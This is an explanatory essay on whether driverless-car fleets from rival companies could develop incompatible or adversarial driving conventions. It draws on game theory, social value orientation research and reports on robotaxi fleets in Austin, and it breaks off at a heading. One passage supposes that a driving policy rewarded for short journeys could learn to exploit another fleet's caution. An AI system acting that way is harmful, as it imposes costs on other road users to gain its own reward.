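# Could self-driving systems with different driving styles develop incompatible or adversarial conventions?

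## What does it mean for driverless cars to have different styles and conventions?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control. Several companies build their own, and their driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now share streets in a growing number of American cities. Road traffic works because drivers can anticipate one another. A company can check that its own cars do this among themselves, but it cannot determine alone whether they can do it with a rival's cars.

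Most of the problem can be seen when two driverless cars from different companies meet on a residential street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. One car has to pull into a gap or reverse. Two human drivers would probably settle which one with a wave or a flash of the headlights, but each driverless car has little more than the other's position and movement to work from.

An ADS turns sensor readings into manoeuvres in three steps. Perception converts the readings into a set of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning compares the manoeuvres available to the car and selects one. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Claire Sands, Waymo's public affairs manager, described the same sequence at a panel in the city: the system identifies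 an object as a child, predicts the child's path and steers around it. Some developers train a single neural network to do all three steps, so the steps are not separate components in their systems. The driving policy is the part of an ADS that turns what the car perceives into manoeuvres.

An oncoming car is harder for a driverless car to predict than a child on the pavement, because the oncoming car's path depends on what the driverless car does. If the oncoming car is also driverless, its software is predicting the first car at the same time. Neither company can inspect the other's software, so each has to infer the other's driving policy from how its cars move. Prediction software developed around human drivers may also predict robotaxis poorly. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a post on his blog about driverless cars, argues that robotaxis trained to cope with erratic humans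 are now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but the concern is reasonable because there were few robotaxis to learn from until recently.

Two driverless cars may perceive the same street differently. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* compares a Waymo with a Tesla Cybercab in an Austin rainstorm. The Waymo builds a three-dimensional model from lidar (laser ranging) and radar, while the Cybercab has eight cameras but no lidar or radar. Two such systems could differ on whether a gap is wide enough, even if they followed the same driving conventions. Business Standard's *Zoox vs Tesla* reports that the robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, has no front or back and can travel in either direction. An approaching driver therefore has one less clue to where it is about to go.

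### Law, custom and style

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each driver follows because they expect the others to follow it, even though another pattern would have worked as well. The standard example is driving on the right, which is better than driving on the left only because everyone else nearby does it.

Legislatures have written the most important driving conventions into law. The City of Austin's public information page *Autonomous Vehicles* states that driverless cars in Texas must comply with all traffic laws, so two companies operating in Austin cannot adopt different rules about which side of the road to use or what a red light means.

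Drivers rely on custom where the traffic code gives no rule. On a narrow street, the driver nearer to a gap often pulls in, or the driver with parked cars on their own side waits, and the habit can vary between neighbourhoods. Austin cannot turn such a custom into a rule for robotaxis because, according to the same page, state law bars Texas cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

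A driving style is a set of lasting tendencies in a driving policy, such as how large a gap it accepts, how closely it follows other cars and how readily it yields. Two cars can obey every law and follow the same conventions but still wait different lengths of time before creeping forward.

Differences in driving style can be harmless or even helpful. Suppose one company's car waits two seconds at a narrow stretch and another's waits six. The first car goes and the second follows, whereas two cars that both wait two seconds could repeatedly start and brake at the same time. Over time, however, other systems can come to rely on such a difference. If the six-second cars always give way, a rival's engineers may tune their planner to expect it, or a policy trained on recorded encounters may learn the pattern without anyone intending it to. The habit then works as a convention, which a software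 update to the six-second cars could suddenly break.

Incompatible conventions are patterns that each work among their own followers but fail when followers of different patterns meet. For example, two companies could program their cars with different rules for the narrow street. Under company A's rule, whichever car is nearer to a gap backs up. Under company B's rule, whichever car entered the narrow stretch last backs up. Each rule always settles who reverses when two cars from the same company meet. But if a B car enters first and stops nearer to a gap than the A car facing it, each car waits because its own rule requires the other to reverse. The result is a deadlock, a state in which vehicles block one another and none resolves it. If the B car had entered last and the A car had been nearer to a gap, both would have reversed, although only one needed to.

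Neither rule is defective, and testing a single company's fleet would not have exposed the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, attributes the problem to the kind of game being played. In a purely competitive two-player game, a designer can in principle find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. When players have common interests, there are often many good solutions that are incompatible with each other, and a player skilled at one can still fail with a partner who has settled on another.

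In a small demonstration in the same report, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, one on the American practice of moving right to let an emergency vehicle through and the other on the Indian practice of moving left. GPT-4 Vision described images of road scenes, and each fine-tuned model chose an action from the description. The mismatched models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without the special training. A language model picking actions from a description is very different from a robotaxi's software, and the researchers created the clash themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a clash of conventions causes failures once it exists, but not that commercial systems have one. This particular clash is very unlikely to arise between two companies that follow the same state's traffic code.

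Behaviour is adversarial when one system gains at another's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. A single wait at a narrow street hardly counts, since one car has to go second. The behaviour starts to be adversarial when the same fleet has to wait again and again because the other fleet's policy exploits its caution. A policy rewarded in training for short journeys could learn to do this simply because pushing forward made other cars brake.

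### Shared goals and different goals

These definitions describe behaviour, whereas Hammond and colleagues classify failures between AI systems by the systems' goals. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to act together, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A car's "goal" can only mean the measure its planner uses to rank possible outcomes, which the company's engineers chose or trained into the planner.

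Hammond and colleagues count agents as having the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, as teammates do when they win or lose a prize together. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can have therefore have different goals, even though they are in matching positions.

Their own example of a nearly shared goal is two autonomous vehicles on one road. A collision would hurt both far more than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, so their common interest in avoiding one outweighs their differences. This is persuasive at speed, but less so on the narrow street with the parked van, where both cars have already stopped and a serious crash is unlikely. Only a minute of the passengers' time and the trouble of reversing are still at stake, and the same two cars now have rival goals because each planner scores its own car going first above the other car going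 first. (The next section works through the payoffs.)

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A standoff between two cars is a conflict in this sense because both would be better off if either one reversed. Conflict therefore doesn't require aggression, and two polite cars can be in conflict when each waits for the other.

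Adversarial behaviour, however, may involve no conflict in this sense. When a fleet that always pushes through meets a fleet that always yields, traffic flows and no time is wasted. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but the yielding company's passengers are the ones who wait every time, which a count of traffic jams would not show.

The distinction between miscoordination and conflict matters most when predicting the effects of better technology. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, though it may persist where decisions take a split second. They are less hopeful about conflict, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because the agents' goals are at odds. On the road, better prediction would help two cars avoid stopping for each other by mistake, but it would also help an aggressive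 driving system estimate more precisely how far it could push other cars.

### Which fleets now share the roads

Austin has the most varied mix of driverless cars on record in the United States. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a trade article on a Chinese news portal, describes it as the only city in the world where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run driverless taxi services. The City of Austin's page lists six companies. Waymo (owned by Alphabet), Tesla and Zoox have deployed, Avride and Volkswagen's ADMT are testing, and Hyundai's Motional is mapping. In a City of Austin briefing, mapping means a person drives the car to collect data, testing means the car drives itself, perhaps with a safety driver, and deployment means it carries paying passengers with no driver. Zoox was the last of the three to deploy. The city still listed it as testing in March 2026, when it began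 rides in Austin for its employees, according to FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin*.

The six companies had about 400 autonomous vehicles on Austin's streets in September 2026, according to city figures that the EFE news agency reported in ABC Color. That was roughly twice the number in the city's summer 2025 briefing.

State figures are newer and more reliable, but they don't break the totals down by city. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to register their driverless vehicles and self-certify that the vehicles meet Level 4. The Next Web (2026) explains Level 4 as the ability to operate with no human driver aboard in normal weather and on typical roads. Waymo had 577 vehicles in the first count and Tesla had 42, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Quartz (2026) also listed 317 for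 Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Zoox.

Six months later the two largest fleets were about the same size. *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), from Tesla Mag, an enthusiasts' magazine that copies the public register, lists 1,302 vehicles for Tesla and 1,297 for Waymo on 11 November. Tesla had reached 1,556 by 25 November, according to the magazine's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Texas Public Radio, using the state's tracker, similarly reports more than 1,500 vehicles for Tesla and 771 added by Waymo in six months, which would bring Waymo to about 1,350. These counts cover vehicles the companies are allowed to run without a driver, some of which may be sitting in depots.

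The change in proportions matters more here than the totals. If the two big fleets mixed evenly and every registered car were in service, about one in eight meetings between their robotaxis would have involved a Waymo and a Tesla in May, and one in two by mid-November. Real fleets do not mix evenly, so these are rough estimates, but they indicate how quickly meetings between rival systems can go from unusual to routine.

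Other cities have two or more of these operators. On 9 November 2026, Tesla opened in San Antonio, where Waymo was already carrying passengers. Mass Transit's *MN*, a report on robotaxi licensing in Minnesota, notes that San Francisco has both Waymo and Zoox.

Many of these meetings would be easy if the cars could communicate. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the other can act accordingly, since neither has a reason to lie. Rival robotaxis apparently can't do this, though the evidence is weak. 凤凰网 reports, in its account of a three-way standoff in Austin in October 2026, that cars of different brands cannot communicate or coordinate in any form, but it cites no company or regulator for this. If the report is right, two rival cars on a narrow street are in effect meeting for the first time, even if their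 companies' fleets have met a thousand times. Researchers call their task zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, with no joint training.

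## Why can two careful drivers fail to agree on who goes first?

Two careful drivers can fail to agree because more than one arrangement would get them both through, and neither can see which one the other has in mind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, makes this precise and explains why some versions of the problem are much harder than others. Agreeing on who goes first is harder than agreeing on which side to pass on, because each driver would rather not be the one who waits, while neither cares which side they take as long as they get past each other.

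### Choosing a side to pass on

Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked lane wide enough for both. Each driver can keep right or keep left. Each scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other. In each cell of the table, car A's score comes first.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pure coordination. "Both keep right" and "both keep left" are both equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by switching sides alone. The scores give drivers no reason to prefer one over the other.

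Keeping right and keeping left are both stable habits once enough drivers share them. If a fraction q of the local drivers keep right, a driver who keeps right gets past a fraction q of the cars they meet, and a driver who keeps left gets past 1 − q. Keeping right is the better choice whenever q is above one half. In a town where everyone else follows the same habit, a lone driver who does the opposite gets stuck at every meeting. But the conventions of a right-keeping town and a left-keeping town are incompatible. When drivers from the two towns meet, one steers to their own right and the other to their own left, and because they are facing each other, both end up on the same side of the lane.

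The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on games like this one in his book *Convention* (1969). His account is arguably still the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if:

- everyone follows it;
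- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that everyone follow some alternative pattern, provided at least all but one followed that one instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

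Lewis's definition applies to a particular group. Company A's cars might satisfy it among themselves, and so might company B's, but if the two fleets follow different patterns, the combined group fails the first condition. Common knowledge between rival companies would be even harder to achieve, though some critics of Lewis, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, think he was wrong to require it.

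Lewis also needed to explain how people coordinate before any convention exists. He borrowed an answer from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) introduced the focal point, a solution that stands out from the others. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the pair's Nobel prize in economics, describes a simpler test in which two people win a prize if they name the same positive whole number, and most pick 1.

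These results are encouraging for human drivers but may not carry over to software. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* links the ability to find focal points to the parties' common frames of reference. Two New Yorkers share a city, but planners from two rival companies may represent even the same street differently. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert also objected that noticing a salient option gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they can assume that others will choose it too. Schelling thought that focal points could not be deduced from the structure of a game and had to be found by experiment. For driverless cars, the equivalent would be to test the two companies' planners together on the same road.

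### The game of chicken

One of Schelling's examples resembles the narrow street. Two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Both drivers want to reach an agreement, but each wants the other to back up. Game theorists call this kind of encounter chicken.

If one car goes and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second loses 1, which is the unit for all the payoffs below. If both yield, they sit facing each other and lose 2 each. If both go, each loses C, which stands for a collision or an emergency stop and is larger than 2.

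| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −C, −C | 0, −1 |
| **A yields** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

There are two equilibria in which each car makes a definite choice. Either A goes first and B yields, or B goes first and A yields. Both are efficient, but each car does better in the one where it goes first.

This version of chicken differs from the textbook one in what happens when both sides hold back. In the Royal Swedish Academy's example, two countries dispute a territory, and both do fairly well if neither sends troops. On a narrow street, both cars waste time if neither goes, so a car that is already yielding wants the other to go. The economist Robert Sugden argued that rules for settling ordinary chicken are not conventions in Lewis's sense, because someone who follows the rule would still rather that everyone else gave way. That objection does not hold here, because a waiting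 car loses 1 if the other car follows the rule and goes, but 2 if the other car also gives way. Even the car that has to wait has a reason to want the other to follow the rule.

If the drivers have no rule, each has to guess. The Royal Swedish Academy considers a third equilibrium more plausible in that case, one in which both sides choose at random. It is called a mixed equilibrium, and the probabilities follow from the payoffs. Suppose that B goes with probability p. Car A's average payoffs are then:

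Going: p × (−C) + (1 − p) × 0 = −Cp

Yielding: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−2) = p − 2

A is willing to randomise only if the two are equal. Setting −Cp = p − 2 gives

p = 2 / (C + 1)

The game is symmetric, so A also goes with probability p. Since the cars choose independently, both go with probability p², both yield with probability (1 − p)², and exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Cost of both going (C) | Chance that each goes (p) | Both yield | Exactly one goes | Both go | Average payoff per car |
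|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | −1.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 64% | 32% | 4% | −1.8 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 96% | 3.9% | 0.04% | −1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0004% | −1.998 |

When the crash penalty C is 9, the cars agree on who goes first in only about a third of encounters. When C is 1,000, both cars yield in almost every encounter. A higher penalty makes crashes rarer but deadlock more common. Any responsible company would give collisions an enormous penalty, so it should expect its cars to fail mostly by waiting too long.

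In the last column, where C = 9, each car loses 1.8 on average without a convention. If one car always went and the other always yielded, the yielding car would lose only 1, so even the car that a settled convention puts at a disadvantage does better than it would without one.

Making both cars bolder doesn't solve this. If each car independently goes with the same probability, the chance that exactly one goes is at most one half. Reaching that maximum requires each car to go half the time, so both go at once in a quarter of encounters. Two cars that differ in boldness can do much better, and they coordinate perfectly if one always goes and the other always yields. This is how a population can end up with a stable mix of assertive and yielding drivers.

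Schelling argued that one side could secure the better role for itself through commitment. A general who burns the bridges behind his own troops can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to plan for an army that will stay. This works only if the commitment is irreversible or carries a heavy penalty for backing out, and it ends badly if both sides commit at once. A driverless car that will always brake for an obstacle has trouble committing to go first, because anyone who knows it will brake can go ahead of it.

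### What the simple model leaves out

The figures in the table come from invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. In the mixed equilibrium, car B's probability of going depends on A's payoffs, because B's choice has to leave A indifferent between going and waiting. If a crash became worse for A alone, B would go less often and A would behave exactly as before, which is hard to believe of real drivers or planners. It is more plausible that drivers will mostly err towards waiting when crashes are very harmful and there is no agreed rule.

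Each car also decides only once in the model, whereas real cars that have both yielded can try again. If they repeated the same gamble at C = 9, they would need about three rounds on average to end the standoff, and one time in nine it would end with both going. At C = 1,000 they would need about 250 rounds. If each round took two seconds, that would be more than eight minutes, although only about one standoff in a thousand would end with both going. Sensible drivers would change their behaviour as the delay grew, so this exaggerates the problem, but it shows how a short hesitation can become a blocked street when each driver is very unlikely to go.

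In the model, each car commits without seeing the other's choice. A real car can creep forward and watch for a response, which helps a great deal. If the other car stays still, the first car can go, and if both creep forward, both can usually stop in time. This makes "both go" much less dangerous on a narrow street than at a fast junction. But creeping forward is only useful if the other driver interprets it correctly, and a planner might take a small forward movement as a claim to go first or as a car stopping slightly late.

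Finally, the model assumes that both cars have an exact description of the game they are playing, but real sensors are noisy and planners react with a delay. Each car may conclude that it reached the narrow stretch first, even though both would have respected the true order.

### Why identical software can fail too

Running the same software in every car would not by itself settle who goes first, because one car must go while the other waits. Identical software is enough for choosing a side to pass on, since the cars then need matching actions, and software that keeps right will produce them every time.

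*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two robots that start in the same place, halfway between two charging bays. Each bay holds one robot, so one has to go left and the other right. They choose at the same moment, without communicating. If the robots run the same deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input), they both go left or both go right, so they can't both charge.

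Any such program can be treated as a rule that converts a car's own view of a situation into an action. In a perfectly symmetric encounter, swapping the two cars would change nothing, so both cars have the same view and the rule gives them the same action. They both go or they both yield, and however clever the program is, it cannot make only one of them go.

Qi and colleagues argue that such symmetry is not rare in practice. One car nearly always arrives a little earlier or stands a little closer to a gap, but a planner may ignore small differences. Suppose it yields whenever two cars arrive within half a second of each other, because its sensors may not reliably detect which came first. Two cars running this planner would then both yield. A more cautious planner would treat more encounters as ties.

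Two stopped cars can break the tie by each waiting a random length of time. One will usually move first, and the other can see this and stay put. The waits have to differ by more than the time each car needs to notice the other moving, or both will set off together. Qi and colleagues say that methods of this kind, which disturb a deadlock at random, are practical but do not guarantee a resolution and may violate safety constraints.

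### Traffic lights and priority rules

A more dependable solution is to give both drivers the same outside signal. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described what is now called a correlated equilibrium. Each player sees a signal linked to the other player's, and neither gains by ignoring their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each scores 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for eating alone. If they randomise separately, as in the mixed equilibrium, each averages 2/3 because they often end up in different places. If they both follow the same coin toss, each averages 1.5.

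A traffic light can settle who goes first in the game of chicken. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so they lose 1 by yielding and would lose C by going. A driver with a green light expects the other to yield, so they lose nothing by going and would lose 2 by yielding. Both do best by obeying the light, even without police. Exactly one driver goes every time, and the average loss falls to 0.5 per driver, compared with 1.8 in the mixed equilibrium at C = 9.

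Most narrow streets have no traffic light, but drivers can use a visible difference between the two cars to decide who goes first. A first-come rule uses the order of arrival, while right-hand priority requires a driver to give way to a car approaching from the right. These rules resemble a solution Sugden proposed for the game of chicken, in which whoever already holds the disputed item fights for it and the other side backs off. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that even a tiny difference in payoffs may be enough if both sides expect the one with more to gain to press ahead.

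Such a rule depends on both drivers applying it and reaching the same answer. Qi and colleagues tested this in a simulation where two vehicles had to swap places in a narrow corridor with a side path that one could pull into. The researchers ran each pairing of strategies 100 times. Some vehicles had a fixed plan for which vehicle should pull aside. Pairs with the same plan succeeded in every run, and pairs with opposite plans failed in every run.

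Other vehicles used a priority rule that let the one nearer to the contested stretch go first. When both vehicles used it, they succeeded in 76% of runs. The failures came when they were almost equally near, because noise and delay could make them disagree about which was nearer. When a vehicle with the priority rule met one with a fixed plan, the success rate fell to between 48% and 65%. A strategy that adapted to the other vehicle's movements succeeded in every pairing. The experiment shows that a shared rule can break down near a tie, and that even a clear rule is little help when the other driver isn't using it. The percentages depend on how the researchers set up their small simulated road, so they don't measure how often real cars would fail.

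Some rules also leave cases undecided. Right-hand priority settles most meetings of two cars at a crossroads, but if four cars arrive together, each has another on its right and all four have to wait. The rule doesn't help when two cars meet head-on, because neither is on the other's right.

### How a population settles on one convention

Conventions can appear without anyone designing them. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) asks readers to imagine that drivers had to get out and negotiate which side to take whenever two vehicles met. People avoid this because they know from past meetings what to expect. Young traces many conventions to a gradual build-up of precedents, including in the history of driving on the left in Europe.

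Young had already worked out the mathematics in an earlier paper. *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) asked whether people could learn to coordinate without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. As Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of Young's work, players in the model remember only the last m rounds of the game. Before acting, each player draws a random sample of s rounds from that memory and uses it to estimate what others are likely to do. The player then chooses the action with the best expected payoff, except for a small chance of doing something else.

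Suppose each driver chooses a side by recalling five past meetings, and keeps right if three or more of those cars kept right. In a town with no settled habit, a run of right-keeping will eventually happen by chance. Other drivers then recall that run and add to it, until nearly everyone keeps right. After that, a driver would have to recall three mistakes out of five to have reason to switch, which is very unlikely if mistakes are rare. Young proved that when mistakes are rare enough, the population will typically spend almost all of its time in one convention. If left and right are equally good, the model favours neither, but it still predicts that people will stay with one side for a very long time.

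Groups that rarely meet can settle on different conventions. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) recounts that Quebec and Ontario originally drove on the right while the rest of Canada drove on the left. The country began switching to the right in the 1920s, though Newfoundland and Labrador did not switch until 1947. *Why do some countries drive on the left side of the road* attributes Canada's change to the convenience of traffic to and from the United States. The different habits seem to have been tolerable while few drivers crossed between regions, but caused more trouble as traffic grew.

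Rival robotaxi fleets may not converge in the same way as they meet more often. Sugden pointed out that learning from precedent works only if people agree on which features of the past matter. Two planners that observe the same car reversing on a narrow street could learn conflicting rules, because the event fits both of the rules described earlier, that the car nearer to a gap reverses and that the last car to enter does.

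Fleets also differ from the crowds in Young's model, where many people independently sample past encounters and make mistakes. A thousand cars with the same driving policy make the same choice in the same situation, and a software update can change all of them overnight. Two large fleets may therefore behave more like two players than thousands. That could speed up agreement, since one company can end a clash by adopting the other's rule. But cars with fixed software won't drift towards agreement, however often they meet, unless one company notices the problem and retrains or reprograms them.

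## Where does a driving system's style come from, and how much do styles differ?

A driving system's style comes from several decisions, and a company may make most of them without thinking about style. Engineers decide how much the planner should penalize delay, which human drivers it should imitate, how it should predict other cars' reactions, and the minimum room it must leave. Waymo and Tesla have both changed how their cars drive since 2025, but there is little independent measurement of how much their driving styles now differ.

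### How style gets into the software

Many planners score each possible manoeuvre and select the one with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum of things the engineers want to avoid, such as delay, hard braking and passing close to other cars.

Suppose a car is near the end of a slip road. It can merge now, in front of an approaching car, or wait for the next gap. In the table, w is the penalty for each second of delay, and all the numbers are invented.

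| | Seconds of delay | Cost of closeness | Cost of making the other car brake | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge now** | 1 | 6 | 3 | w + 9 |
| **Wait** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5w + 1 |

The car merges when w + 9 is less than 5w + 1, which means when w is above 2. At w = 1, merging has a penalty of 10 and waiting has a penalty of 6, so the car waits. At w = 3, the penalties are 12 and 16, so it merges. Both versions of the car have the same sensors and estimate of the danger. A driver behind the second one would call it pushy, although its engineers may only have wanted shorter journeys.

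The penalty for closeness depends on how the planner predicts the approaching car will behave. If it predicts that the other car will slow down early, that penalty might fall from 6 to 2, and merging would have a lower total penalty than waiting at any w above 1. A car with w = 1.5 would switch from waiting to merging. A planner can therefore become more assertive because other cars tend to give way, even if its weights don't change.

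Engineers also set limits that no weight can override. If they forbid any merge that leaves less than two seconds to the car behind, and this one would leave 1.5 seconds, the planner discards it however long the delay. Some limits come from the traffic code, but companies don't always treat the code as absolute. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports an example from Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck is forbidden both to cross a double yellow line and to obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human would.

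Developers can also train a policy to copy recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning. The resulting style depends on whose driving they include. A policy trained on recordings from a dense city centre will probably leave smaller gaps than one trained on recordings from a quiet suburb, and deleting every clip in which a human speeds should produce a policy that drives more slowly. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses recorded driving to infer the weights that would make such driving the best choice.

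Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually in simulation, by adjusting it to increase its reward. Suppose the reward falls by 1 point for each second of delay and by 1,000 for a crash. A merge that saves four seconds then increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.4 percentage points. If the engineers triple the penalty for delay, that limit rises to 1.2 percentage points. Real developers would penalise crashes far more heavily, but the ratio between the two penalties would still affect how much risk the policy takes. Engineers can read w directly in a planner, but they have to test a trained network to find out how bold it is. The policy's style also depends on the other cars in the simulation, especially in self-play, where those cars are copies of the policy.

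### Putting a number on consideration for others

Researchers have condensed one part of style, consideration for other drivers, into a single number called social value orientation (SVO). It is an angle, φ, in this formula:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A larger angle, up to 90°, shifts weight from the driver's own reward to the other driver's. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) names four points on this scale. The table applies them to a driver in the main lane who can make room for a merging car. If the driver makes room, the driver loses 1 unit of reward and the merging car loses none. If the driver closes the gap, the merging car loses 4 units and the driver loses none.

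| Type | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Utility of making room | Utility of closing the gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 2.83 | Closes the gap |
| Selfish (egoistic) | 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Closes the gap |
| Even-handed (prosocial) | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.83 | Makes room |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | Makes room |

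The choice changes at about 14°, where tan φ equals 1/4. A driver who cares only slightly about others will make room if doing so inconveniences them little enough. A car at 0° closes the gap every time, even though it gains nothing from the other driver's loss, so a car can behave adversarially without having a negative angle.

However, more consideration does not settle who goes first. In the game of chicken from the previous section, it makes collisions rarer but standoffs more common. With a collision cost of 9 and no agreed rule, two selfish cars each go 20% of the time, and both yield in 64% of encounters. If both cars are at 45°, each goes 15% of the time, and both yield in 72% of encounters. At 90°, each goes 10% of the time, and both yield in 81%. The even-handed cars at 45° have nothing to compete over, because either order has a total cost of 1, but they still have to agree on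 an order.

### Estimating the angle from human driving

Schwarting and colleagues estimated SVO from recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the drivers seemed to value. Then they computed how a driver would move at each of a range of SVO angles, assuming that every driver responds as well as possible to the others. They treated the angle whose predicted path was closest to the real one as the most likely, and updated the estimate as the merge went on.

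The researchers compared four ways of predicting where the cars would go. The baseline treated the surrounding cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. With the baseline's squared position error set to 1, a game-theoretic model with selfish drivers had an error of 0.947. The error fell to 0.821 when the model used the best fixed SVO angle for each encounter, and to 0.753 when it kept re-estimating the angle. So game theory alone cut the error by 5%, and adding the re-estimated SVO angle brought the reduction to 25%. A model with an extra adjustable number would usually fit somewhat better anyway, so the result doesn't prove that drivers weigh each other's rewards in this way.

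It is also unclear whether the angle measures a lasting style. In one merge, both cars looked selfish after two seconds. By five seconds, the car in the main lane had dropped back to make room and looked more considerate. Once the other car had merged, the main-lane car closed the gap and looked selfish again. Merging drivers were also more competitive than drivers already in the lane, and the difference was statistically significant. Most people are in both positions at different times, so the angle must partly reflect the situation.

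Later researchers used the angle to set the automated car's own behavior. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) builds it into a planner's cost function, and *RACE-SM* (2024) uses it in the reward for a policy that learns to merge. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies it to encounters with pedestrians and allows only angles from 0° to 90°, so that the car yields when it needs to. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) puts the best angle for traffic somewhere between purely selfish and purely altruistic.

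Two companies that chose the same angle could still build cars that drive differently, because "the other's reward" can be calculated in more than one way when there are several other cars. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) uses the total for all the other cars, whereas *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the average as the usual choice. If five cars queue behind a hesitating car and each loses 1, the total loss is 5 and the average is 1. At 45°, using the total would give the queue five times as much influence as using the average.

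Drivers also differ in their personal objectives, so *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver a set of weights on those objectives as well as an SVO. Two cars with the same SVO might accept quite different gaps if one puts more weight on saving time and the other on avoiding braking.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo says it has made its cars more assertive so that they are more predictable and less disruptive. In June 2025, SFist (2025) quoted David Margines, the company's director of product management, as saying that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what other people on the road expect. He also said that Waymo's data showed the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Ludwick told Bindley in December 2025 that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive"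 because they become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the change was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco.

People who share the streets with Waymos describe a change in the same direction. Bindley, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote the December article, told NPR that Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever there was a tie at a four-way stop. She said that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn (KRWG, 2025). One passenger in her article, who has ridden in Waymos for nearly 3,000 minutes, finds that they pass obstacles more closely than a human would. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has been documenting the cars' behaviour, also sees them anticipating more and driving more assertively,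 according to SFist.

These accounts agree about the direction of the change but don't establish its size. Some may not reflect driving style at all. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a video of a Waymo trying to overtake two police cars that were weaving across a motorway to slow the traffic. An assertive driver might do that, but so might a timid one that didn't recognise what the police were doing.

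Crash reports, by contrast, suggest that Waymos are cautious. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the Waymo had made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, as when one stopped in the right-hand lane of a freeway. Waymo may well have become bolder while remaining cautious by human standards. But crash reports are more likely to reveal caution than pushiness, because a driver who brakes to let a Waymo push in usually doesn't generate a report.

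### Tesla's selectable profiles

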